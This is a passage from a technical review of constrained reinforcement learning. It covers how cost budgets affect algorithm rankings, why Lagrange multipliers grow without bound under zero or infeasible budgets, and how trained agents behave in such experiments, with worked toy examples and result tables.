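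Rankings don't always change with the budget. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) tested agents that choose both a type of action and a continuous setting for it. The paper's own method earned the highest average reward late in training on all four tasks, at budgets of both 1.5 and 2. This is a weak test of whether rankings depend on the budget, because the two budgets are close together and the competing methods didn't control cost consistently better at either budget. Still, a method that is better at learning a task may well lead over a range of budgets.

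Testing only a new method at several budgets doesn't show whether its ranking against other methods depends on the budget. Belouadah and colleagues trained their new algorithm, CSPO, at several budgets and found that it remained stable, but they compared it with the other 11 methods only at a budget of 25. On the task where the car drives to goals, CSPO won with a return of 27.1 at a cost of 24.0. PPO-Lagrangian had a higher return, 27.7, but its cost of 26.8 was over the budget. With a slightly looser budget, the order might change.

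### One budget for every task

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, normally set the budget by task: 5 for three runners under speed limits, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. To check whether separate budgets were necessary, they repeated the tests with a budget of 20 for every task.

Their paper is about learning the cost function from comparisons between pairs of episodes. PPO-Lagrangian, which sees the true costs, serves as the reference. The other three methods have to infer the costs: PbCRL is their own, PPO-BT uses the standard model of pairwise comparisons, and RLSF learns which steps are unsafe. The returns on the two hardest tasks were:

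| Method | Push, budget 35 | Push, budget 20 | Button, budget 40 | Button, budget 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4.77 | 1.81 | 8.96 | 2.62 |
| PbCRL | 3.20 | 1.77 | 8.73 | 1.78 |
| PPO-BT | 4.09 | 1.90 | 9.01 | 1.97 |
| RLSF | 1.07 | 0.73 | −2.01 | −2.73 |

Li and colleagues describe this as a collapse to near zero that makes the methods indistinguishable. PPO-Lagrangian lost 62% of its return in Push and 71% in Button. For the running robots, a budget of 20 was four times the usual one, but it raised PPO-Lagrangian's returns by only 1% to 7%. The same budget can therefore be severe for a robot pressing buttons but generous for one running under a speed limit.

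The Button results fit the straight frontier that Spoor and colleagues found. PPO-Lagrangian gained about 0.27 of return per additional unsafe step between their two budgets, and about 0.32 between Li and colleagues' two budgets, which cover a higher range. These rates are close, given that they come from separate implementations.

"Indistinguishable" is too strong, though. At a budget of 20, PPO-BT had a cost of 28.2 in Push and 25.7 in Button, while PbCRL stayed within about one unit of the budget in both. The methods' returns relative to the reference, PPO-Lagrangian, also changed with the budget. In Button, PbCRL earned 97% of PPO-Lagrangian's return at a budget of 40 but 68% at 20. In Push, it earned 67% at 35 and 98% at 20. Li and colleagues report no spread for the uniform test, so the exact percentages may not hold up, but whether PbCRL nearly matches the reference depends on the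 budget in both tasks.

### When changing the budget does little or backfires

Loosening the budget should raise both cost and return. Du and colleagues saw this with their language model, which became more helpful and less harmless as they loosened the threshold. Several recent budget sweeps in simulated control and medicine followed this pattern less consistently.

*OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark of robot hands playing the piano, limited the power used by the motors and tested four budgets between 4.32 and 144. CPO played less accurately at the two strictest budgets, as expected. CUP, another constrained algorithm, played least accurately at the loosest. Neither met the budget of 4.32 within 5 million steps. CUP's result could be noise, since each budget was run with three seeds, but it means a designer couldn't have counted on a looser budget to improve the playing.

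*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) tests a variant of PPO-Lagrangian on a driving task called FormulaOne, with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. The return stayed at about 63.8 and the cost between 40.7 and 46.5, so the agent exceeded every budget and behaved much the same under each. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) presents the sweep more cautiously, because the runs at 15 and 35 used one seed each and a different setting from those at 25. Like the PID result in Goal, this one shows why a sweep has to report cost alongside return. A flat return can mean that the budget is lax, as in Circle, or that training is failing to enforce it.

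In medicine, results can change noticeably within a narrow range of budgets. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) varies the cost limit from 2.8 to 3.3 and measures how often simulated patients' lactate, a blood marker, stays in a safe range. One version of CPO was almost perfectly safe at some limits and noticeably less safe at others, while another was moderately safe at every limit. The paper concludes that designers should choose the limit together with the algorithm and the timing of treatment decisions. This is sensible advice for getting good results from a given algorithm, but it is an uncomfortable way to set a clinical safety limit, because the limit then depends partly on the algorithm.

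### Informative budgets and safe budgets

Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task with at least one budget on a steep part of its frontier and one on a flatter part. They suggest budgets of 20 and 150 for Circle, 15 and 40 for Goal, 50 and 150 for Button, 10 and 50 for Push, 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper, and 5 and 400 for the other three runners. None of these budgets is the usual default of 25.

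This is clearly a better way to compare algorithms than using a single budget, but the specific numbers are provisional. Spoor and colleagues tested only 5 of the 17 with agents trained to a budget. In Circle, agents reached costs below 10 without losing return, which suggests that a budget of 20 isn't strict there. The numbers also come from PPO, and in a preliminary five-seed test on Circle, SAC (an algorithm that reuses old experience) produced a frontier with a different shape and a worse trade-off.

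The recommended budgets aren't based on what would be safe. A budget of 150 in Button allows unsafe contact on 15% of steps. It is recommended because the frontier is flatter there, and nobody has argued that such a robot would be acceptable. A better algorithm could also change the frontier, and the recommendations with it. Spoor and colleagues aim to evaluate algorithms and don't claim that their budgets are safe. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) likewise describe their benchmark's adjustable safety bound as a way to change a task's difficulty.

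The objection is stronger when researchers choose budgets to make the methods do well. Li and colleagues justify their task-specific budgets by saying that tight limits make complex tasks infeasible, so the robot with the hardest task gets the largest collision budget. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raised the cost limit to 0.5 for a comparison because PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to struggle with smaller limits, but PPO-Lagrangian still failed to converge. Du and colleagues chose a threshold of 1.495 for their language model because it gave a good balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. On the scale in their theory, a response with that cost has an 82% chance of being labeled unsafe. Either the learned scale doesn't match the one in the theory, or the threshold isn't a safety requirement in the ordinary sense.

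Choosing budgets this way also hides failures that a designer would want to know about. For example, none of four methods could press buttons well with 20 or fewer collisions per episode. Li and colleagues treat the uniform budget of 20 as uninformative because every method's return collapsed in Push and Button. A designer whose real requirement is 5 would not see this failure in a benchmark that starts at 40.

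A frontier is still useful to a designer who has a safety requirement, because it shows how much return the requirement sacrifices. For PPO-Lagrangian in Goal, the return more than triples when the budget rises from 10 unsafe steps to 25. In Circle, the stricter budget doesn't reduce the return, so there is no reason to allow 25. Whether the extra 15 unsafe steps in Goal are acceptable depends on what the robot would hit.

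## Why can the multiplier grow without bound?

When a robot might hit a person, the obvious cost budget is zero. But the dual update lowers the multiplier λ only when cost is below the budget, and cost can't be negative, so with a zero budget λ can never decrease. Whether λ eventually stops rising depends on the lowest cost any policy can achieve and how closely training approaches it.

### A ceiling when the budget leaves room

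For any fixed λ, training looks for the policy with the best penalized score. The dual function is that best score with the constant λd included:

D(λ) = max over π of [J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)].

D(λ) is never lower than the best return within budget, because a policy within budget has an overspend of zero or less and loses nothing to the penalty. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes D(λ). The dual update does this in small steps, raising λ where the best policy's cost exceeds d, which is where D slopes downward. Paternain and colleagues proved that, with strict feasibility, the lowest value of D equals the best return within budget.

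That equality puts a ceiling on the multiplier. Let λ* be a multiplier that minimizes D, and let J* be the best return within budget. Take any strictly safe policy π_s, and call the unused part of its budget the slack, s = d − J_C(π_s), which is positive. Since D(λ*) is a maximum over all policies, it is at least the score of π_s:

J* = D(λ*) ≥ J_R(π_s) + λ* s.

Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (J* − J_R(π_s)) / s.

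*Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves the bound by contradiction. The policy π_s earns a bonus of λ for every unit of budget it leaves unused. If λ* were above the ceiling, that bonus would raise the score of π_s above J*, which is impossible because J* is the highest score at λ*.

For the delivery robot at d = 0.05, the best return is 3. Waiting earns 0 and leaves a slack of 0.05, so the ceiling is 3/0.05 = 60, which equals the true multiplier. At d = 1, the best return is 7.9 and waiting leaves a slack of 1, so the ceiling is 7.9, although the true multiplier is 2.1. If the long route is used as the safe policy instead, it earns 6 and leaves a slack of 0.9, so the ceiling falls to (7.9 − 6)/0.9 ≈ 2.1. The ceiling is the slope of the line from the safe policy to the best policy within budget, and a safe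 policy that earns almost nothing can make that line much steeper than the frontier at d.

Theorists often replace the numerator with the largest possible return. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, which gives a ceiling of 1/s. Ding and Lavaei's *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2023) allows a reward of up to 1 on each of H steps, which gives H/s. When costs are never negative, the slack s can't exceed d, so for a 1,000-step episode H/s is at least 40 at d = 25, at least 1,000 at d = 1 and at least 100,000 at d = 0.01.

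The true multiplier may be far lower. The robot's, for example, stays at 60 however small a positive budget gets. But when the multiplier's value is unknown, an algorithm has to allow for the whole range. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) relies on strict feasibility to limit its search to a finite interval. The interval's width also affects how much data learning requires. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) proves a guarantee for learning from a fixed dataset. In that guarantee, the multipliers range up to 1 + 1/s and the number of samples grows as 1/s², so reducing the slack s to a tenth requires about a hundred times as much data.

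Ding and colleagues call strict feasibility a mild assumption because designers usually know of some strictly safe policy. That is reasonable for a budget of 25 unsafe steps, but it can't be true at zero. They require a minimum amount of "utility", which is between 0 and 1 on each step, and let the minimum be as high as 1/(1 − γ), the most that any policy can collect. If the utility is 1 on a safe step and 0 on an unsafe one, requiring the maximum is the same as setting a zero budget. No policy can exceed the maximum, so the assumption excludes a zero budget.

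### With a zero budget, the multiplier can only rise

Setting d = 0 reduces the dual update to

λ ← λ + η J_C(π).

Under a zero budget, λ can only rise or stay where it is, because the cost J_C is never negative. If λ starts at zero, its value after any number of updates is η times the sum of all the costs measured so far. Under an ordinary budget, by contrast, later episodes with costs below d offset earlier violations.

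Suppose an untrained robot takes 50 unsafe steps per episode during its first 100 updates, and η = 0.01. With a budget of 25, λ climbs to 25. If the robot then improves to 15 unsafe steps per episode, λ falls by 0.1 per update and returns to zero after 250 updates. With a budget of zero, λ climbs to 50 and keeps rising by 0.15 per update after the robot improves. Even if the robot took no unsafe steps after the first 100 updates, λ would stay at 50.

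Measurement noise has the same lopsided effect when the budget is zero. With a positive budget, an unlucky batch of episodes raises λ and a lucky one lowers it. With a zero budget, an unlucky batch still raises λ, but even the luckiest batch, with a measured cost of zero, leaves it unchanged.

### A finite multiplier may still be enough

The ceiling on λ* fails at a zero budget because it would require dividing by a slack of zero. *Online Primal-Dual Mirror Descent under Stochastic Constraints* (2019) notes that strict feasibility is sufficient for an optimal multiplier to exist and for the set of optimal multipliers to be bounded. Strict feasibility is not necessary for existence, so a finite optimal multiplier may still exist at a zero budget.

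A finite optimal multiplier always exists if the problem has finitely many states and actions and some policy has zero cost. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) shows how to write such a problem as a linear program, meaning that the objective and all the constraints are linear. It describes a policy by how often the policy uses each action in each state, with later uses discounted. The return and the cost are then weighted sums of these frequencies, and the rules for moving between states become linear equations. By a standard theorem, a linear program that has an optimal solution also has finite optimal multipliers, even if the constraints have no slack.

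In the robot example with d = 0, the dual function is the largest of three scores: 0 for waiting, 6 − 0.1λ for the long route and 10 − 2λ for the shortcut. It falls from 10 at λ = 0 to 0 at λ = 60 and then stays at 0. The best return at zero cost is also 0, so every λ of 60 or more is an optimal multiplier. At d = 0.05, waiting scores 0.05λ because its budget is unused, so the dual function rises again after 60. That upward slope brings λ back down when it overshoots, which the flat slope at d = 0 does not do.

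This is also why Ding and Lavaei are right that the multiplier may have no finite upper bound without strict feasibility. Every finite value from 60 up is an optimal multiplier, so there is no largest one.

If training always found the exact best policy, the robot's multiplier would eventually stop growing. With η = 0.5, λ rises from 0 to 3 in three updates while the robot takes the shortcut. The robot then switches to the long route, which adds 0.05 per update, so λ needs about 1,140 more updates to reach 60. Once λ passes 60, the robot waits, and λ never changes again because the cost of waiting is exactly zero.

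A finite multiplier can still be impractically large. To deter an action that earns 6 and has an expected cost of c, λ has to reach 6/c. Each time the robot takes the action, λ rises by only ηc, so deterring it takes about 6/(ηc²) updates, which means rarer harms take longer to deter. Deterring the long route, with c = 0.1, takes about 1,200 updates. For a route with an expected cost of 0.001, it takes 12 million, and the robot would take that route throughout, despite its budget of zero.

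### Why the multiplier keeps climbing anyway

Real policies give every action some probability. A common choice is the softmax policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to e^(score/τ). The temperature τ sets how much the agent explores, and at a low temperature it nearly always takes the best-scoring action. The robot therefore always has some chance of taking the long route, so there is always some cost to add to λ.

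A short calculation, worked out here for the robot rather than taken from a paper, gives the rate. Once λ has passed 60, waiting scores 0, the long route scores −0.1(λ − 60) and the shortcut is too far behind to matter. The probability of the long route is then roughly e^(−0.1(λ − 60)/τ), and its cost is 0.1. Treating the updates as continuous, with t counting updates since λ reached 60,

dλ/dt ≈ 0.1η e^(−0.1(λ − 60)/τ).

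Each increase in λ makes the next one smaller. The solution is

λ ≈ 60 + 10τ ln(1 + 0.01ηt/τ).

With τ = 1 and η = 0.5, λ is about 99 after 10,000 updates and 122 after 100,000. Every tenfold increase in the number of updates adds about 23. The approximation slightly overstates the growth at first, because it ignores how evenly the robot divides its episodes between waiting and the long route when λ is near 60. λ grows without limit but very slowly, and the robot becomes steadily safer, taking the long route in about 2% of episodes by 10,000 updates.

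With even a tiny positive budget, λ could settle at a finite value. At d = 0.001 and τ = 1, the budget allows the robot to take the long route in 1% of episodes, and it takes the route that often when λ ≈ 106. If it takes the route less often, λ falls.

The multiplier grows faster if exploration has a fixed minimum. Suppose the designer forces the robot to take the long route in at least 1% of episodes so that it keeps learning about that route. Its cost is then at least 0.001, and λ rises by at least 0.001η at every update. A zero-cost policy exists, but this robot isn't allowed to use it. The multiplier's growth depends on the lowest cost among the policies that the agent can represent, which may be higher than the lowest cost among all policies.

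Paternain and colleagues avoided this problem in their demonstration. Their agent crosses a grid by one of two bridges, and the constraint is to stay off the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The agent's softmax policy could not have met a 100% requirement, but allowing the remaining 1% lets the multiplier settle at a finite value.

### When no finite multiplier is optimal

The argument from linear programming requires finitely many states and actions, but most robots have continuous controls. Suppose an agent chooses a speed v between 0 and 1, with a reward of v and a cost of v². The reward increases with speed, but at speeds near zero the cost is negligible compared with the reward.

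Under a budget d, the best speed is √d, so the return–cost frontier is also √d. Choosing speeds at random doesn't help, because it raises the average cost for the same average speed. The correct multiplier is the frontier's slope, 1/(2√d), which is 5 at d = 0.01 and 50 at d = 0.0001, and grows without bound as d approaches zero. The Slater bound, with standing still as the safe policy, is √d/d = 1/√d. This is twice the correct multiplier, so in this example the bound's growth reflects real growth in the multiplier.

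At a budget of zero, the agent should stand still, but no finite λ makes that the best choice. The penalized score is v − λv². For λ above 0.5 it is highest at v = 1/(2λ), which is always more than zero. The dual function there is 1/(4λ), which gets as close to the correct return of 0 as anyone likes but never reaches it. The cost of the best policy is 1/(4λ²), so

dλ/dt = η/(4λ²), which gives λ ≈ (3ηt/4)^(1/3) after many updates.

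This is another toy problem, but it shows that λ can grow without limit even when the agent doesn't explore randomly and chooses the exact best speed for each λ. Doubling λ halves the speed and takes eight times as many updates.

The multiplier can also grow without bound when the cost is an indicator. Let v measure how tightly a robot cuts a corner, and suppose the robot earns a reward of v and passes too close to someone with probability v². Each near miss costs 1, so the expected cost is still v² and the calculation is unchanged. If risk fades smoothly as the robot gives people more room, there may be no finite multiplier that makes it fully cautious.

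### A budget that no policy can meet

Now suppose pedestrians sometimes walk past the depot, so that even waiting has an expected cost of 0.02, and the designer sets d = 0.01. Every policy exceeds the budget by at least 0.01, so λ rises by at least 0.01η at every update. Once λ reaches 75, waiting, the safest option, has the best score. The multiplier then keeps rising linearly, although no further increase can reduce the cost.

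Waiting has a score of −0.01λ, so the dual function D(λ) also keeps falling as λ grows, and no λ minimizes it. "The multiplier is infinite" is therefore an accurate summary of an infeasible problem. Paternain and colleagues describe the multiplier as infinite in this sense in a theorem about neural-network policies. To bound how much performance a network loses compared with the best possible policy, they consider the same problem with slightly tighter constraints. The amount of tightening depends on how accurately the network can imitate an arbitrary policy. They note that if no policy meets the tighter constraints, the multiplier for the tightened problem is infinite and their lower bound on performance drops to minus infinity.

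Any budget stricter than zero is negative, and no policy can meet a negative budget when costs are never negative. The guarantee is therefore empty at a zero budget for any network that isn't a perfect imitator, however close it comes. This doesn't prove that the network will perform badly.

Whether the multiplier grows without bound depends on where the budget lies relative to the lowest attainable cost, not on whether the budget is zero. In the depot with pedestrians walking past, the lowest attainable cost is 0.02. A budget of 0.021 has a finite multiplier of 75. At exactly 0.02, every multiplier from 75 up is optimal, just as every multiplier from 60 up was optimal at a zero budget without pedestrians. At 0.019, λ rises without bound. A designer seldom knows the lowest attainable cost before training.

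The multiplier grows very differently in the three toy problems over a long run. The figures below use η = 0.5, with τ = 1 for the softmax robot. Counting starts when λ reaches 60 for the softmax robot and 75 for the infeasible budget.

| Updates | Zero budget, softmax robot | Zero budget, choice of speed | Infeasible budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78 | 7 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 16 | 125 |
| 100,000 | 122 | 33 | 575 |
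| 1,000,000 | 145 | 72 | 5,075 |

Early in training, a designer who sees λ pass 80 can't tell whether the budget is impossible or the agent is just slow to stop exploring. The cost helps distinguish the two cases. For the softmax robot it shrinks toward zero, roughly in proportion to 1/t, while under the infeasible budget it levels off at 0.02. However, a fixed minimum of exploration can also make the cost level off above the budget.

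Besides capping λ, one way to stop its growth is to pull it back toward zero. Ding and Lavaei do this when they can't assume strict feasibility: each dual update also subtracts a small amount proportional to λ. The multiplier then settles at a finite value, but the agent no longer meets the budget there. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that the violation equals the strength of the pull times the multiplier. With a strength of 0.0001, the original robot under a zero budget would settle at λ = 60 with a cost of 0.006, which means taking the long route in 6% of episodes. Under the infeasible budget, λ would settle at 100, where the pull balances the unavoidable violation of 0.01.

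### How a large multiplier drowns the reward

Since every multiplier above 60 is optimal, λ could reach 5,000 without harm if the agent knew each option's reward and cost exactly. Suppose the robot can also take an underpass with no pedestrians, which earns 2 at a cost of 0. At any λ, the underpass scores 2 points more than waiting at the depot, so a robot with exact scores would use it.

A learning agent has only an estimate of the cost, and because it trains on the penalized reward r − λc, λ multiplies any error in that estimate. The robot will reliably prefer the underpass only if its error in comparing the two costs is smaller than 2/λ. This limit is about 0.03 at λ = 60, but 0.002 at λ = 1,000 and 0.0004 at λ = 5,000. If the cost critic wrongly predicts a cost of 0.001 for the underpass, the robot at λ = 5,000 will subtract 5 points from an option worth 2 and stay at home.

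More data can reduce such errors, but typically only in proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so a multiplier ten times as large requires a hundred times the data for an equally reliable choice. Hong and Tewari's sample requirement contains the same square. Without strict feasibility, Ding and Lavaei add a correction to the estimated constraint values so that a large multiplier can't amplify the estimation error.

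Many implementations of PPO-Lagrangian divide the combined signal by 1 + λ to keep policy updates manageable. This stops the penalty from growing without limit, but it shrinks the reward. The reward's weight becomes 1/(1 + λ), which is 1.6% at λ = 60 and 0.02% at λ = 5,000. The underpass's 2-point lead shrinks to 0.033 and 0.0004 points, respectively.

The agent's exploration can erase such a small lead. With a softmax policy at a temperature of 0.01 on these rescaled scores, a robot choosing between the underpass and waiting picks the underpass 96% of the time at λ = 60, 55% at λ = 1,000, and close to 50% at λ = 5,000. It still avoids the long route almost perfectly, because the weight on cost stays near 1.

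This problem is separate from that of the parked robot, which is sometimes the only policy a zero budget allows. Without an underpass, waiting is the only policy with zero cost, so never leaving the depot is optimal under that budget. If there is an underpass, the robot could earn reward safely, so staying at the depot is over-conservative even under a zero budget.

### Limits on what any algorithm can learn

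A different algorithm might avoid unbounded multiplier growth, but Chen and colleagues proved a limit that applies with or without a multiplier. They study offline learning, where the agent can't experiment and must learn from a fixed set of N recorded transitions. Each constraint requires the discounted total of a utility, which lies between −1 and 1 at each step, to be at least zero.

Their theorem is that for any offline algorithm, there is a problem without strict feasibility on which its expected violation is at least of the order of

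min{ 1/(1 − γ), √(S C / ((1 − γ)³ N)) }.

Here S limits the number of states, and C limits how poorly the data may cover the safe policy's behavior. The constructed problem has a single constraint and no reward, so the algorithm doesn't have to trade safety against reward. At each of many states, the agent chooses between two actions. One leads equally often to a good state worth +1 and a bad state worth −1, and the other leads slightly more often to the bad one. The best possible total is exactly zero, and the agent can achieve it only by choosing the balanced action at every one of these states.

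Chen and colleagues make the difference between the actions so small that an algorithm can't reliably tell them apart from N samples. Any algorithm then gets a sizable fraction of the choices wrong in at least one version of the problem, and with no slack, every wrong choice violates the constraint. If some policy had a total well above zero, an algorithm could aim for a stricter constraint and still satisfy the original one despite its mistakes. Chen and colleagues' method does this, and it achieves zero violation with high probability when the amount of slack is known and there is enough data.

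They conclude that strict feasibility is necessary for an offline algorithm to ensure zero violation. This is true of a guarantee that covers every problem of this kind, but particular problems without slack can be easy. If the designer already knows that waiting at the depot has zero cost, an algorithm that always waits never violates the constraint and needs no data. Quadrupling the number of samples also halves the bound, so it rules out guaranteeing exactly zero violation but not guaranteeing a very small one.

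The result doesn't carry over directly to a zero budget on unsafe steps, because the construction depends on utilities that can be positive or negative. With such utilities, a bad outcome may just be bad luck with a balanced action. With an indicator cost, a single unsafe step proves that an action isn't perfectly safe. Actions with a clean record are harder to judge. If an action has caused no harm in 1,000 independent trials, its true rate of harm could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Ten times as many clean trials would lower that bound to about 0.03%, which is faster progress than in Chen and colleagues' problem, but no finite number of trials would lower it to zero.

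Hong and Tewari defend strict feasibility as a mild assumption on different grounds. They argue that if a designer knows some policy meets the constraint, loosening the threshold slightly is enough to create slack. This works mathematically. Raising the robot's budget from 0 to 0.001 makes strict feasibility hold, with a multiplier of exactly 60. But the designer must know that the original budget was feasible, and the requirement changes from never incurring the cost to rarely incurring it. The slack is also very small, and in their analysis the data requirement grows as 1/s², where s is the slack. For the agent choosing its speed, the multiplier is about 16 at a budget of 0.001 and 500 at 0.000001, so the original difficulty returns as the budget approaches zero.

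## What do trained agents do under zero or impossible budgets?

Under a zero budget the multiplier λ never falls, but it may still be small when training ends, so the theory doesn't determine how trained agents behave. In experiments, some agents kept a small cost that they couldn't eliminate, and others collapsed or stopped doing their task. A few did the task well with almost no violations.

### Budgets of 0.5, 0 and −1

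*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) trained agents in Safety Gym with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. Both algorithms brought the average cost per episode down to 0.5 when that was the budget, but neither reached zero when the budget was 0, even after training had converged.

Because the agents' costs hovered around the threshold, He and colleagues moved it below zero, where no policy can meet it. At −0.1, CPO had almost no violations, and at −1 it had none, but its return dropped sharply. PPO-Lagrangian behaved as it had at 0. CPO's result shows that a budget of 0 was feasible, so infeasibility can't explain why PPO-Lagrangian missed it.

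He et al. explain CPO's behavior by suggesting that a negative budget makes it consider only the constraint. This fits how CPO works. If no policy within one small step meets the budget, CPO ignores reward and takes the step that lowers cost most. With a budget of 0 and a cost of 0.05, a small step can look like enough to meet the budget, so CPO soon returns to pursuing reward. With a budget of −1, the cost always exceeds the budget by at least 1, so a small step is less likely to look like enough.

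For PPO-Lagrangian, they argue that a negative budget applies about the same penalty at each update as a zero budget. The dual update only partly supports this. Each update raises λ by ηJ_C at d = 0 and by η(J_C + 1) at d = −1. The second increase is only 2% larger when the agent's cost is 50, but three times as large when the cost is 0.5. At d = −1, λ also keeps rising even if the violations stop. A long run at d = −1 should therefore end with a noticeably larger multiplier than one at d = 0.

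A larger multiplier may not have helped, though. In implementations that divide the training signal by 1 + λ, cost has 95% of the weight at λ = 20, and doubling λ only raises that to 98%. Lowering the budget also gives the agent no new information about which actions are dangerous. If poor cost estimates caused the remaining violations, giving those estimates more weight wouldn't eliminate the violations.

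### A cost that starts before the danger does

He et al. blame the cost function. An indicator cost is sparse, so the agent gets no signal until it is already unsafe. Their tasks with solid pillars use an indicator, but in those with hazard zones the cost is how far inside the zone the robot is. This cost is also zero everywhere outside the zone, so the sparseness argument still applies. But sparseness may be only part of the problem. A robot that clips the edge of a zone incurs almost no cost, and when the cost falls to zero this smoothly, there may be no finite multiplier that makes the agent fully cautious.

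They first tried designing denser costs by hand:

- **Charge for approaching.** The robot pays for any distance it moves toward the nearest obstacle. CPO quickly reached zero violations but earned little. PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero and kept a good return.
- **Charge for approaching, refund for retreating.** Neither algorithm reached zero violations. Without discounting, the total cost is just the starting distance minus the final distance, so a robot can drive through a hazard for free if it ends up as far away as it began.
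- **Charge 1 for every step that doesn't increase the distance.** Violations all but disappeared, along with much of the return.

AutoCost replaces this trial and error with an automated search. Each candidate is a neural network with 41 parameters that converts the robot's obstacle-sensor readings into an extra cost, which training adds to the original one. The search started with 50 random candidates. For each, it trained one CPO agent and one PPO-Lagrangian agent to drive a simple robot to goals among hazards, then measured the original cost. The best 10% advanced to the next round with random changes. Once more than 10% of candidates produced zero violations, the ones with the highest return advanced. The search took 54 hours, compared with about 4 hours for an ordinary training run.

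With a budget of 0, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO both reached zero violations on four tasks with the simple robot when the winning extra cost was added, and neither did without it. The search hadn't used three of those tasks. The extra cost also worked for both algorithms with a car-like robot. With a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, but CPO never learned the task, with or without the extra cost. The extra cost lowered returns, although the paper's abstract calls performance comparable.

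The winning network assigns its cost to the area just outside the hazards, which creates a safety margin. A wide enough hand-built margin also eliminated violations, but with a much lower return, and building one requires knowing the size and distance of every hazard.

In He and colleagues' plots, neither algorithm with the extra cost brought the combined cost down to its budget of 0. No policy could have done so, because the network's output passes through a sigmoid function, which is always above zero, so every step has some cost. The remedy for missing a zero budget therefore made the budget impossible to meet, and λ could never stop rising. The remedy still worked because the extra cost varies with the robot's position, so the agent could learn to steer away before reaching a hazard. Subtracting 1 from the budget gave PPO-Lagrangian no such signal.

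### An impossible constraint that breaks training

An impossible constraint did far more damage in an experiment by Roy and colleagues. For 7.5 million steps, they required an agent in their Arena environment never to touch the ground, which it couldn't do because it always lands after a jump. For the last 2.5 million steps, they replaced this requirement with an achievable one.

The multiplier λ kept rising throughout the impossible phase. Eventually the critics' prediction errors diverged and the agent's performance collapsed. Switching to an achievable constraint could do little to lower λ because the second phase was only a third as long as the first. Under a plain dual update, λ would return to zero only if the agent's average underspend in the second phase were three times its average overspend in the first.

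Roy and colleagues trained a separate critic for the reward and for each cost, so a large λ didn't inflate the critics' targets. They attribute the collapse to the policy updates, which grew with λ until learning became unstable. Their agents used SAC, while PPO and CPO both restrict how far the policy can move in one update. That restriction may be why He and colleagues' agents didn't collapse under an impossible budget and Roy and colleagues' agents did, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

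Roy and colleagues' solution was to normalize the multipliers. Training adjusts an unrestricted number zₖ for each constraint k, and the weights are

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)),

where a₀ is a constant that stands for the reward. The reward gets whatever weight is left over, so all the weights add up to 1. In the same experiment, the normalized multiplier and the critics' errors stayed bounded.

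Normalizing prevents oversized updates, but the reward's weight can still approach zero. With one constraint, that weight is 1/(1 + exp(z − a₀)), which is 0.7% when z exceeds a₀ by 5 and about 0.005% when it exceeds a₀ by 10. An agent under a constraint it can't meet may therefore train stably while learning almost nothing about its task.

### Five achievable constraints and an ignored task

This can happen even when the budgets are possible to meet. The Arena agent learned its task within 3 million steps under any one of Roy and colleagues' five limits. With all five, it still wasn't reaching its goal after 10 million steps, even with normalized multipliers.

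Once reaching the goal became a constraint too, the agent reached it while staying within all five limits. The limits were therefore compatible with the task, and the original agent was over-conservative. Any attempt to cross the arena risked breaking a limit, and the multipliers penalized such attempts before the agent had learned to avoid violations. Adding constraints also reduces the reward's weight. If every z exceeds a₀ by 3, that weight is 4.7% with one constraint and 1% with five.

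This run would look like a success from its cost curves alone. Every cost is within budget, so the multipliers can fall, but a small decrease doesn't help unless the agent happens to find a route to the goal that stays within all the limits. The over-conservative policy can persist long after the multipliers have stopped rising.

### A multiplier that rises while the agent stays unsafe

A rising multiplier normally pushes the agent toward safety, though sometimes too far. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) gives an example where it has no effect. The paper's algorithm, CA-MAMBA, trains teams of agents mostly inside a world model, a simulator learned from experience. The policy learns from costs the world model predicts, while the dual update uses costs measured in the real environment.

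Their example has one step, two actions and a budget of 0. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. The unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, but the world model has no data on this harm and predicts a cost of 0 for both. At any λ, the policy compares

- safe action: 0 − λ × 0 = 0
- unsafe action: 1 − λ × 0 = 1

and chooses the unsafe one. The measured cost is 1, so λ rises by the same amount at every update, forever, and the policy never changes.

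The example also works with a positive budget. With d = 0.5, the safe action is well within budget, so strict feasibility holds and the theory guarantees a finite optimal multiplier. But the policy would still choose the unsafe action, and λ would still rise without bound, though half as fast. A diverging multiplier therefore doesn't prove that the budget is infeasible or even tight.

The failure requires the predicted difference in cost to be exactly zero. If the model predicted a cost of 0.01 for the unsafe action, the policy would switch to the safe one once λ passed 100. In CA-MAMBA's experiments, the world model underestimated real cost by about a third on one StarCraft map. The dual update can make up for a uniform shortfall of that kind.

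### When a high multiplier raises the cost

That map is a battle between two teams of eight marines. The cost is the number of units the team loses, plus the number that survive if any enemies are still alive at the end, so hiding until time runs out has the same cost as losing every unit. Shmueli and Shperberg set a budget of 0 and compared several ways of choosing the multiplier over 100,000 steps. They rescaled the reward and cost signals so that λ = 1 weights them equally.

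| How λ was set | Final λ | Cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Dual update on predicted cost | 0.22 | 2.49 | 95% |
| Dual update on measured cost | 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
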